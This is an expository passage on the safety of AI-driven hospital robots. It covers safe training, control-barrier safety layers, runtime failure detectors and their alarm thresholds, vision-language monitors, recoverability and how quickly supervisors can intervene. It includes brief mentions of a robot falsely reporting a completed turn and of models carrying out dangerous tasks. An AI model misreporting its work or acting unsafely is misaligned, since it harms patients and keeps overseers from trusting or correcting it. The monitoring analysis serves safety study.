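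Such a plan could work for a robot that gives drinks to disabled patients, if the robot is legally a device. The maker might promise to retrain the model only to recognise new cups, to rerun the whole set of difficult scenes, and to withhold any version that does worse on a scene with a risk of serious harm. Changes must stay within the device's intended use, so the plan could not add turning patients in bed. But tests that cover only the cups would miss any change in how the arm moves near a face.

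For task A, carrying supplies, the robot is probably not a medical device, so no such plan exists and the hospital has to rely on its contract. The contract should at least forbid updates made without telling the hospital. This matters most for robots that depend on a general AI model hosted by another company, because that company may replace the model for reasons unrelated to hospitals.

### Will wider training data make the problem disappear?

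Many developers think distribution shift is a temporary problem because models trained on more homes, robots and hospitals will meet fewer new situations and handle those better. Substantial evidence supports this. Wang and colleagues found that models with large-scale pretraining were more robust to changes in lighting and camera. Fei and colleagues found that models with more varied training were generally more robust, with a rise of about 30 percentage points from π0 to π0.5. GR00T-H, which had extra surgical training, performed far better than ACT on a new wound.

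Sceptics reply that a hospital will always produce cases that nobody tested. They can also point to π0.5, which scored about 85 per cent on LIBERO-Plus but 63 per cent on LIBERO-MOR. The two benchmarks use the same 40 tasks, but LIBERO-MOR includes other kinds of change. Part of the gap may come from LIBERO-MOR's strongest settings, some of which no robot could handle. Developers have also had a year to choose designs that do well on LIBERO-Plus, so its scores may overstate how robust the models are to changes that no benchmark covers. A model also cannot learn what a red lid means on this ward from recordings from other hospitals, however many there are.

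Both sides can be right, because wider training lowers the failure rate in new situations, while the sceptics are concerned with how often new situations arise. A hospital can estimate how often they arise with a method that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. Suppose observers watch nurses give 10,000 drinks and sort them into kinds, and 50 of those kinds occur exactly once. Then about 50 in 10,000 future drinks, or 0.5 per cent, will be of a kind the observers have not yet seen.

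If the aim is less than one harm in 100,000 drinks, the harm rate within that unfamiliar 0.5 per cent has to be below one in 500, even if all the other drinks are harmless. A general model might well achieve this, and an outside team could test it with about 1,500 staged scenes that the developers have never seen. The result would still depend on which scenes the team thought to stage. The maker can also reduce the 0.5 per cent by allowing only one type of cup, one approach to the bed and a short list of patients, though this would make the robot less flexible.

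## Safety layers and failure detection while the robot is working

However many situations a maker tests, a robot on a ward will sometimes encounter an untested one. Its safety then depends on what happens in the second or two after a movement starts to go wrong. Some developers train the VLA model itself to avoid dangerous movements. Others assume the model will sometimes be wrong and put separate checks between it and the motors.

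### Training the model to be safe

A model that has learned to keep clear of people can choose a safe route from the start. SafeVLA, a training method described in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, aims for this. Its developers define unsafe events, deliberately provoke them, and give each kind a cost. Training then searches for the model $\pi$ that does its tasks best without exceeding a budget for each cost:

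$$\max_\pi \; E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{j,t}\Big] \le d_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for progress at step $t$, $c_{j,t}$ is the penalty for the $j$-th kind of unsafe event at that step, and $d_j$ is the limit on the total penalty for that kind. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

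The symbol $E$ means an average over many attempts, which is a weakness when the robot works with patients. Suppose a blow to the face counts as 1 against a budget of 0.001. If we ignore $\gamma$, a model that hits one patient in every 1,000 stays within the budget.

Later methods aim to improve how the robot behaves when it is close to danger. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a second network to estimate, from camera images, the situations in which the robot can still stay safe. Training rewards progress on the task when the robot is well inside this safe region, and rewards moving back from the edge when it is close to it. Across five benchmarks, the method reduced the cumulative cost of unsafe events by 57 per cent on average, and its task success rate was 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's. Even if this large reduction also applied to blows to the face, a robot that would have hit 100 patients while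 giving 100,000 drinks would still hit 43.

Google DeepMind has focused on semantic hazards, where a robot performs a movement correctly but the movement is wrong in the circumstances. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes how to write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language, and how to amend it automatically. Amendment can raise the scores of both generated and human-written constitutions on ASIMOV, a set of safety questions. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that DeepMind also trained its Gemini Robotics-ER models on such questions.

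The ASIMOV score is the share of answers that agree with human judgements of safety, so it measures a model's answers about a scene, not how an arm moves. These can differ in safety, as when VLA models carried out tasks that a general vision-language model recognised as dangerous.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that trained-in safety can't be enough. A model that usually behaves well can still go wrong in an unfamiliar situation, and if its only safeguards are trained in, nothing outside the model stops the movement. Catastrophic failures are also rare in real-world data, so the model has few examples of what it most needs to avoid. *VLSA* (2025) adds that training with rewards and penalties treats safety as a soft objective and sets no explicit limit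 on the robot once it is working.

Kim, Chen and colleagues criticize developers who add only one safety check. A filter that checks distances cannot detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model that can detect this is too slow to prevent a collision. They propose monitors for perception, planning and control that feed two gates. The decision gate rejects unsuitable plans, and the action gate tests each command before it reaches the motors.

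*SafeDojo* (2026), which favours training, objects that interventions during use do not train the model to avoid risks that build up over a long task. For example, a separate check may stop an arm that has become wedged between the bed rail and the patient, but the model will choose the same route next time.

Few developers rely on one approach alone. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), DeepMind's models reason about safety before acting and can also trigger low-level systems such as collision avoidance. A major advantage of a separate safety layer is that it can stay the same when the maker retrains the VLA model, so engineers can keep much of their evidence about the layer for the safety case. They have to gather new evidence about the model's trained-in caution for each version.

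### How a safety layer handles one movement

In task B, handing a drink to a patient in bed, a safety layer would work through the following steps for every command, perhaps fifty times a second:

1. The VLA model proposes a movement, for example "move the cup 1 centimetre towards the patient".
2. The layer reads its own sensors and calculates where the arm would be after that movement, and how fast it would be going.
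3. It compares the result with fixed limits on speed, on distance from the patient, and on the force the arm may exert.
4. It passes the command unchanged, alters it to the nearest command within the limits, or blocks it.

The safety layer can respond when a patient moves while the arm is still carrying out a chunk of actions planned from an earlier image. Its response does not depend on why the model chose the movement, so engineers can test it with deliberately bad commands.

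Changing commands one at a time can disrupt the smooth motion of an action chunk, so *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) filters the whole chunk at once. In one example, π0 had to reach past a bottle. The filter bent the path around it, and the robot still finished the task.

### A hand approaching a patient's face

Many safety layers use a *control barrier function*, a number $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a gripper near a face, a natural choice is

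$$h = d - d_{\min}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the face and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance allowed. The layer accepts a command only if $h$ would not shrink too fast:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the arm must slow down as it nears the limit. If the gripper moves straight towards a patient who is lying still, $h$ falls at the gripper's speed $v$, so the condition becomes

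$$v \le \alpha\,(d - d_{\min})$$

With a minimum distance of 10 centimetres and an $\alpha$ of 2 per second, the speed limit at a distance of 40 centimetres is 60 centimetres per second, so a command of 50 centimetres per second passes. If the model keeps commanding that speed, the layer cuts it to 40 centimetres per second at a distance of 30 centimetres and to 10 centimetres per second at 15 centimetres, and it stops the approach at 10 centimetres.

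Now suppose that the gripper is 15 centimetres away and the patient leans forward at 30 centimetres per second. The gap may close at only 10 centimetres per second, so the arm has to retreat at 20. If it cannot retreat that fast, or a bed rail is in the way, no command satisfies the condition. The standard filter in *LIBERO-Safety* includes a slack term for such cases, which lets the robot break the limit by as little as possible. A limit that developers call hard may therefore give way in the situation that worries a nurse, and a hospital should ask how the layer behaves when no safe command exists.

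### What the calculation depends on

The safety layer needs an accurate measurement of the patient's position. If its camera overestimates the distance between the gripper and her face by 12 centimetres, the layer still measures 12 centimetres when the gripper touches her, and allows a speed of 4 centimetres per second. An error this large can occur even when the sensors are working. If a patient leans forward at 30 centimetres per second, an image that is half a second old shows her face 15 centimetres behind its current position. A blanket or a raised hand can also hide her face completely.

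A larger minimum distance allows for such errors, but if it is too large, the robot cannot bring the cup to the patient's hand, which may be close to her face. The layer therefore needs separate limits for the face and the hand. It probably needs a neural network to tell them apart, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the layer was meant to remove.

Task C, turning a patient in bed, requires the robot to touch her, so a minimum distance cannot protect her. Force and pressure limits would have to replace it, but none yet exist for frail skin.

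Engineers must also be able to express the hazard as geometry or force. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work that uses barrier functions for semantic constraints too. A rule such as "do not hold water above a laptop" is easy to express geometrically because it defines a region the cup must not enter. Spilling is harder to define. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) covers filters that learn such hazards from camera images. In one test, the robot spilled the contents of a bag. A learned filter prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. The paper traces part of the difficulty to training with "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which give the filter little warning until the last moment, and proposes a smoother measure.

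A barrier of this kind cannot stop the robot from giving a patient an unsafe drink. If she must not swallow thin fluids, handing her one is unsafe however slowly and gently the robot moves, and the arm's distance from her face is the same as it would be for a patient who can drink them safely. The decision gate needs to make a yes-or-no check against her record before the arm moves.

### Scoring an attempt while it runs

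A safety layer checks each movement separately, so it may pass every command even when the attempt is plainly failing, such as when the gripper has missed the cup and carries on without it. A *failure detector* monitors the whole attempt and estimates whether it is going wrong.

*SAFE* (2025) estimates whether the robot is failing from the long list of numbers that the VLA model's last layer holds before the model outputs a movement. The researchers found that these numbers tend to lie in the same region when the robot is failing, even in different tasks. They trained a very small network to turn the list into a single score, using the robot's attempts labelled only as successes or failures.

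The team tested SAFE on simulated tasks and measured how often it scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. SAFE reached about 82 per cent on tasks in the training data and 78 per cent on new tasks, compared with 74 per cent on new tasks for the best rival method. SAFE also takes less than a millisecond to compute, whereas methods that generate ten different chunks and compare them make π0 take about 50 per cent longer.

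The alarm may still come late. In two failures on a real robot, SAFE raised the alarm after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. The usual scoring does not reflect such delays. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failure as detected if the warning comes at any point in the attempt, and reports the time of detection separately. The first measure alone would therefore count an alarm as a success even if it came after the robot had spilled water on a patient.

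SAFE is also trained on labels that describe the task, not the patient, so there is no reason to expect a high failure score when the robot smoothly hands a cup to someone who cannot swallow safely.

### Where to set the alarm

Many researchers set the alarm threshold for a score with a method called *conformal prediction*. In its simplest form, the maker records 99 successful handovers that were not used in training, notes the highest score in each, and uses the 95th lowest of these as the threshold. If the next successful handover is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 per cent chance of landing in the top five, above the threshold, and setting off a false alarm.

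SAFE uses a version in which the threshold changes during the attempt, because scores naturally rise and fall as a task proceeds. For a chosen false alarm rate $\alpha$ (not the $\alpha$ of the barrier condition), the guarantee is

$$P(\text{an alarm at any time} \mid \text{the attempt succeeds}) \le \alpha$$

This holds for any model and any score, which makes it attractive for a safety case. But it doesn't cover missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

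The guarantee also assumes that new attempts are statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones. Night lighting or a ward full of confused patients breaks that assumption. So does a new task, so the guarantee did not strictly apply in SAFE's own tests on new tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make SAFE more robust to such differences by changing the attempts used for training and calibration. Retraining the VLA model also breaks the assumption, because it changes the internal numbers that SAFE uses. A detector of this kind therefore needs recalibration after every update, unlike a safety layer that depends only on positions and forces.

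Even when the assumption holds, the 5 per cent is an average across patients. If a fifth of patients have a tremor and set off false alarms in 21 per cent of their successful handovers, and the rest do so in 1 per cent, the average is still 5 per cent, but the robot would interrupt the patients who most need help with a cup most often.

### How well the newer detectors do

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (November 2026) reports the strongest results. At one setting, its detector caught 99 per cent of failures with 3 per cent false alarms, typically 10 time steps after the failure began. A rival method caught 95 per cent with 6 per cent false alarms and took 25 steps to detect them.

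Its results on a physical robot were much weaker. In a task with a stove, the best detector caught 8 of 11 failures and raised a false alarm in one of 8 successful attempts. With only 11 failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 94 per cent. In a task with two cups, the detector caught 8 of 14 failures. It caught all six that occurred at the second cup but missed all four at the first, because those attempts ended before reaching any state it had learned.

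Recording enough failures to train such a detector is slow, and for task C it would be unethical with real patients. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses no recorded failures. It raises the alarm when the model's internal numbers are unlike those from its training data, or when successive chunks are inconsistent about where the arm should go. This can raise false alarms, because a general-purpose robot often meets unfamiliar situations that it handles well, a weakness the SAFE paper points out in similar methods.

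*ReAP* (2026) is designed to give earlier warning by predicting what the scene will look like after a proposed movement and scoring that prediction before the robot acts. A patient with a cup near her mouth needs a warning this early, but its reliability is limited by the accuracy of the predictions.

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the type of failure, because a robot that has lost its grip on a cup should respond differently from one that has reached for the wrong cup. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested a method for doing this on a real robot. The method identified the right type of failure about 54 per cent of the time in familiar tasks, but only 22 per cent in new ones, where guessing would give 20 per cent.

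### A second model as lookout

A vision-language model that monitors the robot from outside needs no access to the robot's own network, and in principle it can detect dangers that engineers did not list in advance. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on recordings of wheeled robots moving among people and obstacles, which is close to task A, carrying supplies along a corridor. Three open models with seven to eight billion parameters labelled each of 34,912 moments as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The team then checked whether a "potentially unsafe" label came before each of 86 unsafe events, such as contact or a very close approach.

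The best configurations gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events. The team counted a warning as usable only if it left the robot time to react and brake, and came no more than a few seconds before the last moment when the robot could still do so. Even with the longest window, five seconds, the best configuration gave a usable warning for only 19 events (22 per cent). It warned too early for 49, too late for 11, and not at all for 7.

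An early warning can be useful, since a robot could slow down in response. But a model that labelled every moment dangerous would also warn before every event. One of the two configurations that warned before 84 events labelled only 54 per cent of all moments correctly, while a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 72 per cent. The most accurate configuration reached 73 per cent.

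No configuration recognised more than 1.06 per cent of the moments when a situation was actually unsafe. Farooq and colleagues suggest that blur and blocked views at the moment of contact may partly explain this. They used general models not trained for the job, and larger or specially trained ones may do much better. On this evidence, though, a hospital should keep the laser scanner that stops its delivery robot.

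### What supervision gains and what it costs

Ghaleb and colleagues evaluated the whole process, from uncertainty score to intervention, in their simulated tasks under changed conditions. Their software converted OpenVLA's uncertainty about its next action into an estimated probability of failure. The robot continued if this probability was below 0.2, paused and observed again if it was between 0.2 and 0.5, and switched to a conventional motion planner if it was 0.5 or higher.

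Raw uncertainty is a poor estimate of risk, so the team first used 200 recorded attempts to adjust it to match how often the robot failed. Across the test conditions, this reduced the average gap between predicted and actual failure rates from about 30 to 10 percentage points. The team compared this calibrated supervisor with a simpler one that handed over to the planner whenever the unadjusted uncertainty passed a fixed level.

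| Under changed conditions | No supervision | Calibrated supervisor | Crude threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 57.5% | 77.2% | 89.5% |
| Attempts with a collision | 71.7% | 66.9% | 43.4% |
| Interventions per attempt | none | 11.5 | 21.6 |
| Running time per attempt | 1.5 s | 5.1 s | 8.7 s |

The calibrated supervisor raised the success rate by almost 20 percentage points but hardly reduced collisions. The crude threshold improved both more because it intervened nearly twice as often. At a bedside, avoiding collisions matters more than saving seconds, so many hospitals would prefer the crude threshold, provided that the interventions are automatic and nobody has to answer 21 calls per drink.

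The results were also sensitive to the calibrated threshold. In a replay of unsupervised attempts, a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged 97.1 per cent of the failed attempts but interrupted 34.3 per cent of the successful ones. Lowering it to 0.4 would have interrupted 65.3 per cent of the successes, while raising it to 0.6 would have flagged 85.9 per cent of the failures.

With the calibrated supervisor, more than nine in ten of the remaining collisions happened after the supervisor had stepped in, which is the most worrying result for healthcare. The robot was pausing to look again in 63.7 per cent of the collisions, and the planner was in control in 28.1 per cent. The planner had no model of small loose objects, and on a ward it might also have no model of a patient's hand. A pause or a change of controller has to be tested as thoroughly as the VLA model itself.

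These gains are not directly comparable with the 57 per cent reduction in ShieldVLA, because the robots, tasks and definitions of an unsafe event differ. The simulations included no people, and Ghaleb and colleagues make no claim about physical robots.

### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose that a robot fails in one of every 1,000 attempts to hand over a drink. Its detector catches 95 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful attempts. In 100,000 attempts there are 100 failures, and the detector catches 95 of them. There are also 99,900 successes, which produce 4,995 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is right is therefore

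$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.019$$

or about 2 per cent. At 100 drinks a day, staff would get five alarms a day and a genuine one about every ten or eleven days. They would soon stop hurrying.

A failure detector's alarms are less likely to be right when the robot fails less often. Laboratory tests rarely reveal this because failures are so common in them. SAFE's real-robot data, for example, contain 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. If 95 per cent of a detector's alarms were right with that mix, only 68 per cent would be right if the robot failed in one attempt in ten.

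Even a better detector would raise mostly false alarms. With the 99 per cent detection rate and 3 per cent false alarm rate reported in November, only about 3 per cent of alarms would be correct. If a detector caught 95 per cent of failures, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent for half of its alarms to be correct. The simple conformal method needs at least 999 recorded successes to set a threshold that strict, and a stricter threshold usually misses more failures.

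Another option is to require two detectors to agree. If both have the original figures and err independently, about 27 per cent of joint alarms are right, but the pair catches only 90 per cent of failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two signals in this way, one for unfamiliar camera images and one for erratic movements, and still predicted 91 per cent of failures. Where a failure could endanger people, the paper suggests raising the alarm when either signal is high, which catches more failures and catches them sooner, but also causes more false alarms. Two detectors that share a dirty camera will not err independently, so requiring them to agree may help less than the calculation implies.

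A detector can be worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false. In the example, it reduces unnoticed failures from 100 to 5 in 100,000 attempts. Five false alarms a day matter little if each one only makes the arm hold still for a second and check its grip, but they are a serious burden if each one calls a nurse away from another patient, and dangerous if stopping halfway leaves a weak patient holding a full cup.

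## Recoverability: whether a failure can be stopped or undone

An alarm helps a patient only if someone can still respond effectively. *Recoverability* is the degree to which staff or safety devices can notice a failure, interrupt it, reverse or treat its effects, and limit those effects. These four parts come from *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, a viewpoint by Liu and Liu (2026) published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* on 26 November. Liu and Liu include treatment, which they call "clinical compensability", because a doctor can set a broken wrist even though nobody can undo the break.

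Reliability is how often a robot fails, and recoverability is whether a failure can be stopped or undone. A supply robot that leaves one box in ten at the wrong station is unreliable, but a porter can fetch the box. A robot that drops one patient in 100,000 is extremely reliable, but the fall may leave that patient permanently unable to walk.

The harm rate depends on how often the robot fails dangerously and on what fraction of those failures injure someone. Engineers can estimate that fraction without waiting for accidents by causing failures on purpose and counting how many a person or a safety device stops in time, provided that the staged failures resemble real ones.

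### The four parts in the three tasks

| | Task A: carrying supplies | Task B: handing over a drink | Task C: turning a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone notice the failure? | A collision, at once; a wrong delivery, when somebody needs the gloves | A spill, at once; water in the lungs, perhaps days later | A slipping patient, at once; a catheter pulling under the sheet, perhaps not |
| Can anyone interrupt it? | Nearly always | Until the patient drinks | Easily at the start, with difficulty halfway |
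| Can anyone reverse or treat it? | Usually, by fetching the box | A wet gown, yes; a lung infection, often | Bruises heal; a hip fracture may disable a frail patient for good |
| What limits the damage? | Low speed and light loads | A lid, cool water and a small cup | Very little, because the patient's own weight does the damage |

The main weakness in task B is detection, so a better brake would not help a patient who has silently inhaled water. Task C is weakest at interruption, and a better alarm would do little once the patient is already slipping.

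Liu and Liu's *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (2026), an earlier paper about software agents, distinguishes reversible actions from recoverable situations. A surgeon cannot undo an incision, but the patient normally recovers because staff watch for bleeding and know how to treat it. If a robot falsely reports that it has turned a patient in bed, the error is easy to correct, but only until the patient develops a pressure sore.

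Liu and Liu call the remaining opportunity for correction the *recovery margin* and divide it into three reserves. If a patient chokes in task B, her biological reserve is the few minutes before lack of oxygen damages her brain. The operational reserve is the staff and equipment that can reach her within those minutes. The epistemic reserve is the information they need to recognize that she is choking. Plenty of one reserve does not make up for a lack of another, so five nurses at the station cannot help if none of them knows she is choking.

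### Why an emergency stop is not always a safe state

A *safe state* is one the robot can enter after a fault so that nobody is at further risk. *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）*, a guide to governing AI in robots from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, recommends that a robot enter a preset safe state when its sensor readings contradict each other or its surroundings fall outside its operating range. The maker still has to determine the safe state for each moment of each task.

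Emergency stops on industrial machines either cut power to the motors at once or brake the machine first and then cut power. Both work well for a saw or a press, where the movement is the danger, but less well when the machine is holding something up.

In task A, stopping is usually enough, because a stationary supply robot is only an obstacle. But it is dangerous if it blocks a fire exit or a resuscitation team. In those cases, staff need a way to release the brakes, and the robot must be light enough for one person to push aside.

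In task B, the safe state depends on how far the handover has gone. While the gripper still holds the full cup above the patient, a slow retreat with the cup upright is better than a sudden stop, because stopping may spill the cup and an arm with locked brakes may keep a nurse from reaching her. Once the patient is holding the cup, a retreat could drag her forward, so the arm should support the cup's weight and yield to her pull until help comes. This requires power and a working force sensor, but an emergency stop would switch off the power.

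Halfway through task C, the patient is balanced on her side with the robot's arms supporting part of her weight. If the arms go limp, she may roll off the bed, and if they lock, they may press on her ribs while a nurse tries to free her. She is safe only flat on her back or settled on her side against a cushion, so after a fault the robot must be able to move her into one of those positions without relying on the part that failed. For example, a backup controller with its own battery might lower her slowly. A bed that turns patients by tilting the mattress avoids much of this problem, because the mattress still supports the patient if the power fails.

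### Recoverability as a limit on authority

The central claim of Liu and Liu's viewpoint is that a robot must demonstrate competence before it may act on patients, and that the recoverability of its "credible failures" further limits how much it may do. Suppose a robot has turned a dummy 10,000 times without a mistake, but nobody could rescue a patient from a bad turn. On their view, the record does not entitle the robot to turn patients alone.

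The definition of a "credible" failure should cover more than the failures seen in tests, or it would permit too much, but not every imaginable failure, or it would forbid almost everything. A hazard analysis provides a starting list, but someone has to decide when the list is complete, and the maker has an interest in keeping it short.

Liu and Liu put the claim into practice with a "physical entrustment ladder". Entrustment is a term from medical training, where a supervisor first watches a trainee perform a procedure and later allows her to do it alone. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of clinical robots, describes a comparable progression, in which clinicians move from direct control to active decision-making, then to intermittent intervention, and finally to supervisory oversight. On a ward, those stages might look like this:

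1. The robot moves only while a nurse holds down a button.
2. A nurse at the bedside approves each task before the robot starts.
3. The robot works alone, and a nurse nearby steps in when it calls.
4. The robot works alone, and staff check its results afterwards.

Task A could reach the fourth stage. Task B might reach the third for patients who can swallow safely. Task C should stay at the first or second until the robot has a safe state halfway through the turn.

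A robot should also be able to lose authority. In their paper on software agents, Liu and Liu propose that an agent's permissions narrow automatically when the recovery margin shrinks, and that only a person may restore them. Under this rule, a robot that hands out drinks on its own by day might need a nurse at the bedside to do so at night, when only one nurse covers the ward.

Other researchers set some limits by type of task. *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics* starts with supply transport and similar work, and allows help with repositioning patients only after staged validation. It permanently excludes giving medicines, whatever the evidence. Ranking tasks by recoverability could produce a different order. A nurse watching a robot hand over a single sealed tablet can take the tablet back before the patient swallows it, which is easier than catching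 a patient halfway through a turn.

The viewpoint also offers a checklist called PACER-AI. Its five items are listed here with examples for task B:

- perception reliability, such as whether the cameras find a transparent cup in dim light;
- action scope and actuation envelope, meaning what the robot may do and how fast, how far and how hard it may move;
- clinical context and control locus, including which patients may have a drink and who can stop the arm;
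- evidence through action-grounded validation, which means testing the robot's perception, decisions and movements together;
- recoverability, responsibility and forensic sufficiency, the last of which means records good enough to reconstruct an accident.

Most of these items also appear in a good safety case. Liu and Liu say they are combining existing safeguards into a way of authorising particular actions, and do not propose a separate regulatory regime. They describe the framework as conceptual and say it needs empirical validation, so there is no evidence yet that a hospital using it would injure fewer patients.

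### Turning a patient: restrict, redesign or refuse

In Liu and Liu's example decision flow for repositioning a patient, failing a recovery criterion leads to restriction, redesign or refusal. Task C shows what each outcome could mean in practice.

If the robot cannot detect a catheter pulling tight under the sheet, the hospital could *restrict* it to patients without catheters or drips, though many patients who need turning have one. If nobody can safely stop the turn halfway, the maker could *redesign* the robot so that an inflatable wedge follows the patient's back as she rolls. The wedge would support her at every angle, making it much safer to stop.

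One wrong movement could permanently paralyse a patient with an unstable spinal fracture. The hospital should not let the robot turn her, even if the robot has met every other criterion. It might still authorise the robot for other patients on the same ward.

### Human errors can be irreversible too

Nurses also drop patients, and the fractures are just as permanent. If irreversible harm disqualifies a robot, why does it not disqualify a nurse?

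Suppose nurses seriously injure a patient once in 50,000 turns and a robot does so once in 200,000 (both figures are invented), and nobody can intervene once the patient starts to slip. A strict recoverability rule would exclude the robot, and patients would suffer four times as many serious injuries as they would with it. The case against the rule is even stronger on a ward where, without the robot, nobody would turn the patient. Liu and Liu acknowledge this problem for software agents. They write that hospitals should weigh restrictions against realistic alternatives, because narrowing an agent's authority can also cause harm.

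Injury figures understate how often nurses recover from their own mistakes. A nurse who feels a patient stiffen and hears a gasp can change her grip before the patient is hurt, and a colleague is often holding the patient's other side. A fracture is as irreversible when a nurse causes it as when a robot does, but the nurse has more chances to prevent it. A flaw in a vision-language-action model can also affect every robot that runs it, whereas one nurse's bad habit affects only her own patients.

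These differences matter less as robots improve, and they cannot justify an absolute ban. Medicine already accepts some irreversible robotic actions. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* cites a first-in-human study in which a robotic tool autonomously gained access to the inner ear for a cochlear implant. According to the review, narrow, validated steps like this will probably come first, within procedures that clinicians supervise.

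A better rule is that the harder a failure is for staff to stop or undo, the more evidence of reliability a maker needs before the robot may act alone. For task C, that could mean hundreds of thousands of turns without a serious injury. The robot would still stay at the lower stages of the ladder for now, but it could eventually move up if the evidence were good enough.

### Whether a supervisor can act in time

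If a maker cannot make a task recoverable by design, it may propose that a nurse supervise the robot. She can prevent an injury only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{reach}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{injury}}$$

The terms on the left are the times she needs to notice the problem, decide what to do, reach the robot or its stop button, and halt the robot. The term on the right is the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the injury.

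In task B, suppose the gripper is 30 centimetres from the patient's face and moving towards it at 20 centimetres per second when she leans forward at 30 centimetres per second. The gripper reaches her face in 0.6 seconds. A person waiting with a finger on a button takes about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, and longer to judge whether a movement is dangerous. An alert nurse holding the button might just stop the robot in time, but a nurse across the room would not. In task C, a patient who rolls off a bed 60 centimetres high hits the floor in about a third of a second.

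Choking leaves more time to intervene than a blow to the face. A nurse who can reach the bed within 30 seconds, as the safety claim for task B requires, has a good chance of helping a choking patient if someone or something alerts her. She can do almost nothing to stop a blow, so automatic limits on speed and force have to prevent it.

Stopping a robot is also quicker than taking it over. In 20 trials in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), operators of an industrial robot took 3 to 10 seconds to go from stopping it to controlling it by hand. They then completed the task in 19 trials, but in the other the robot collided with itself and the operator did not realise. Similarly, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts to bring itself to a stop.

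Healthcare has few comparable figures. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls time the most crucial factor when an automated system hands control to a surgeon, but finds that researchers rarely assess the handover. Liu and Liu propose interrupting software agents at random and comparing clinicians who had been following the case with clinicians who had not. They would count a takeover as complete only when the clinician understands the situation and accepts responsibility, because acknowledging an alert doesn't prove either. The same test would suit task C, where a nurse called from another bay has to work out which way the patient was turning, where her lines run and which arm is holding her up.

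Familiarity with a robot may make people slower to intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels and to help it once in each of four scenarios. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who waited until closer to the point where the robot got stuck, apparently to let it solve the problem itself. Waiting is sensible in a tunnel, where the robot only loses time, but a nurse who has often seen a robot correct itself may wait in the same way while a patient slips. The study is weak evidence for this because it included only five experienced operators and no patients.

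Some nurses want to be present anyway. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, a critical care nurse said that a robot should not enter the patient's room unless the nurse is there. All the patients in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot did the work. But a nurse who has to stand beside the robot for every drink could hand over the cup herself. Having a nurse at the bedside makes more sense for task C, where one nurse and a robot might do work that otherwise takes two nurses.

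### One person watching several robots

Hospitals could save more staff time if one person in a control room supervised many robots. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, studied how to divide a robot's failures between a remote operator and a local operator in the room. In their earlier user study with a nursing-assistant robot, local operators resolved failures in about 10 to 50 seconds and remote operators in 40 to 90. They used these times to simulate one operator of each kind, with a time limit of 50 to 100 seconds depending on urgency.

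The remote operator met the limit 55 per cent of the time when the software assigned failures at random, and 82 per cent when it matched each failure to the operators' abilities and workload. Matching also raised the team's overall success from 78 to 95 per cent. The local operator always succeeded, but only because the slowest local time was no longer than the strictest limit.

Better allocation helps, but even the strictest time limit was far too long for a patient who is falling. Some failures also require someone on site. A remote operator cannot lift a cable off the floor or pick up an object too large for the gripper, and could not catch a patient.

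More robots per operator also means longer waits. If one remote operator looks after ten robots, each robot calls for help twice an hour, and each call takes 40 to 90 seconds, the operator is busy 36 per cent of the time. If calls arrive independently and the operator answers them in order, about the same percentage of calls have to wait, for an average of 53 seconds. With twenty robots, 72 per cent have to wait, for about two minutes. If a network fault or a bad update affects all the robots at once, the calls arrive together and the waits are much longer. Most alarms may also be false, which gives the operator little reason to treat any one as urgent.

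### Network delay and lost connections

A remote operator sees the ward after a short delay, and the robot receives each command after a further delay. *Telesurgery of Microscopic Micromanipulator System "NeuRobot" in Neurosurgery* (2009) measured how delay affected a practice task with a surgical robot. By the third session, the task took an average of 63.5 seconds with a direct connection, 66 seconds with a delay of 300 milliseconds, 82 seconds with 500 and 107 seconds with 700. In the first session, it took 157 seconds with the longest delay. These figures are rough because each average comes from only four measurements.

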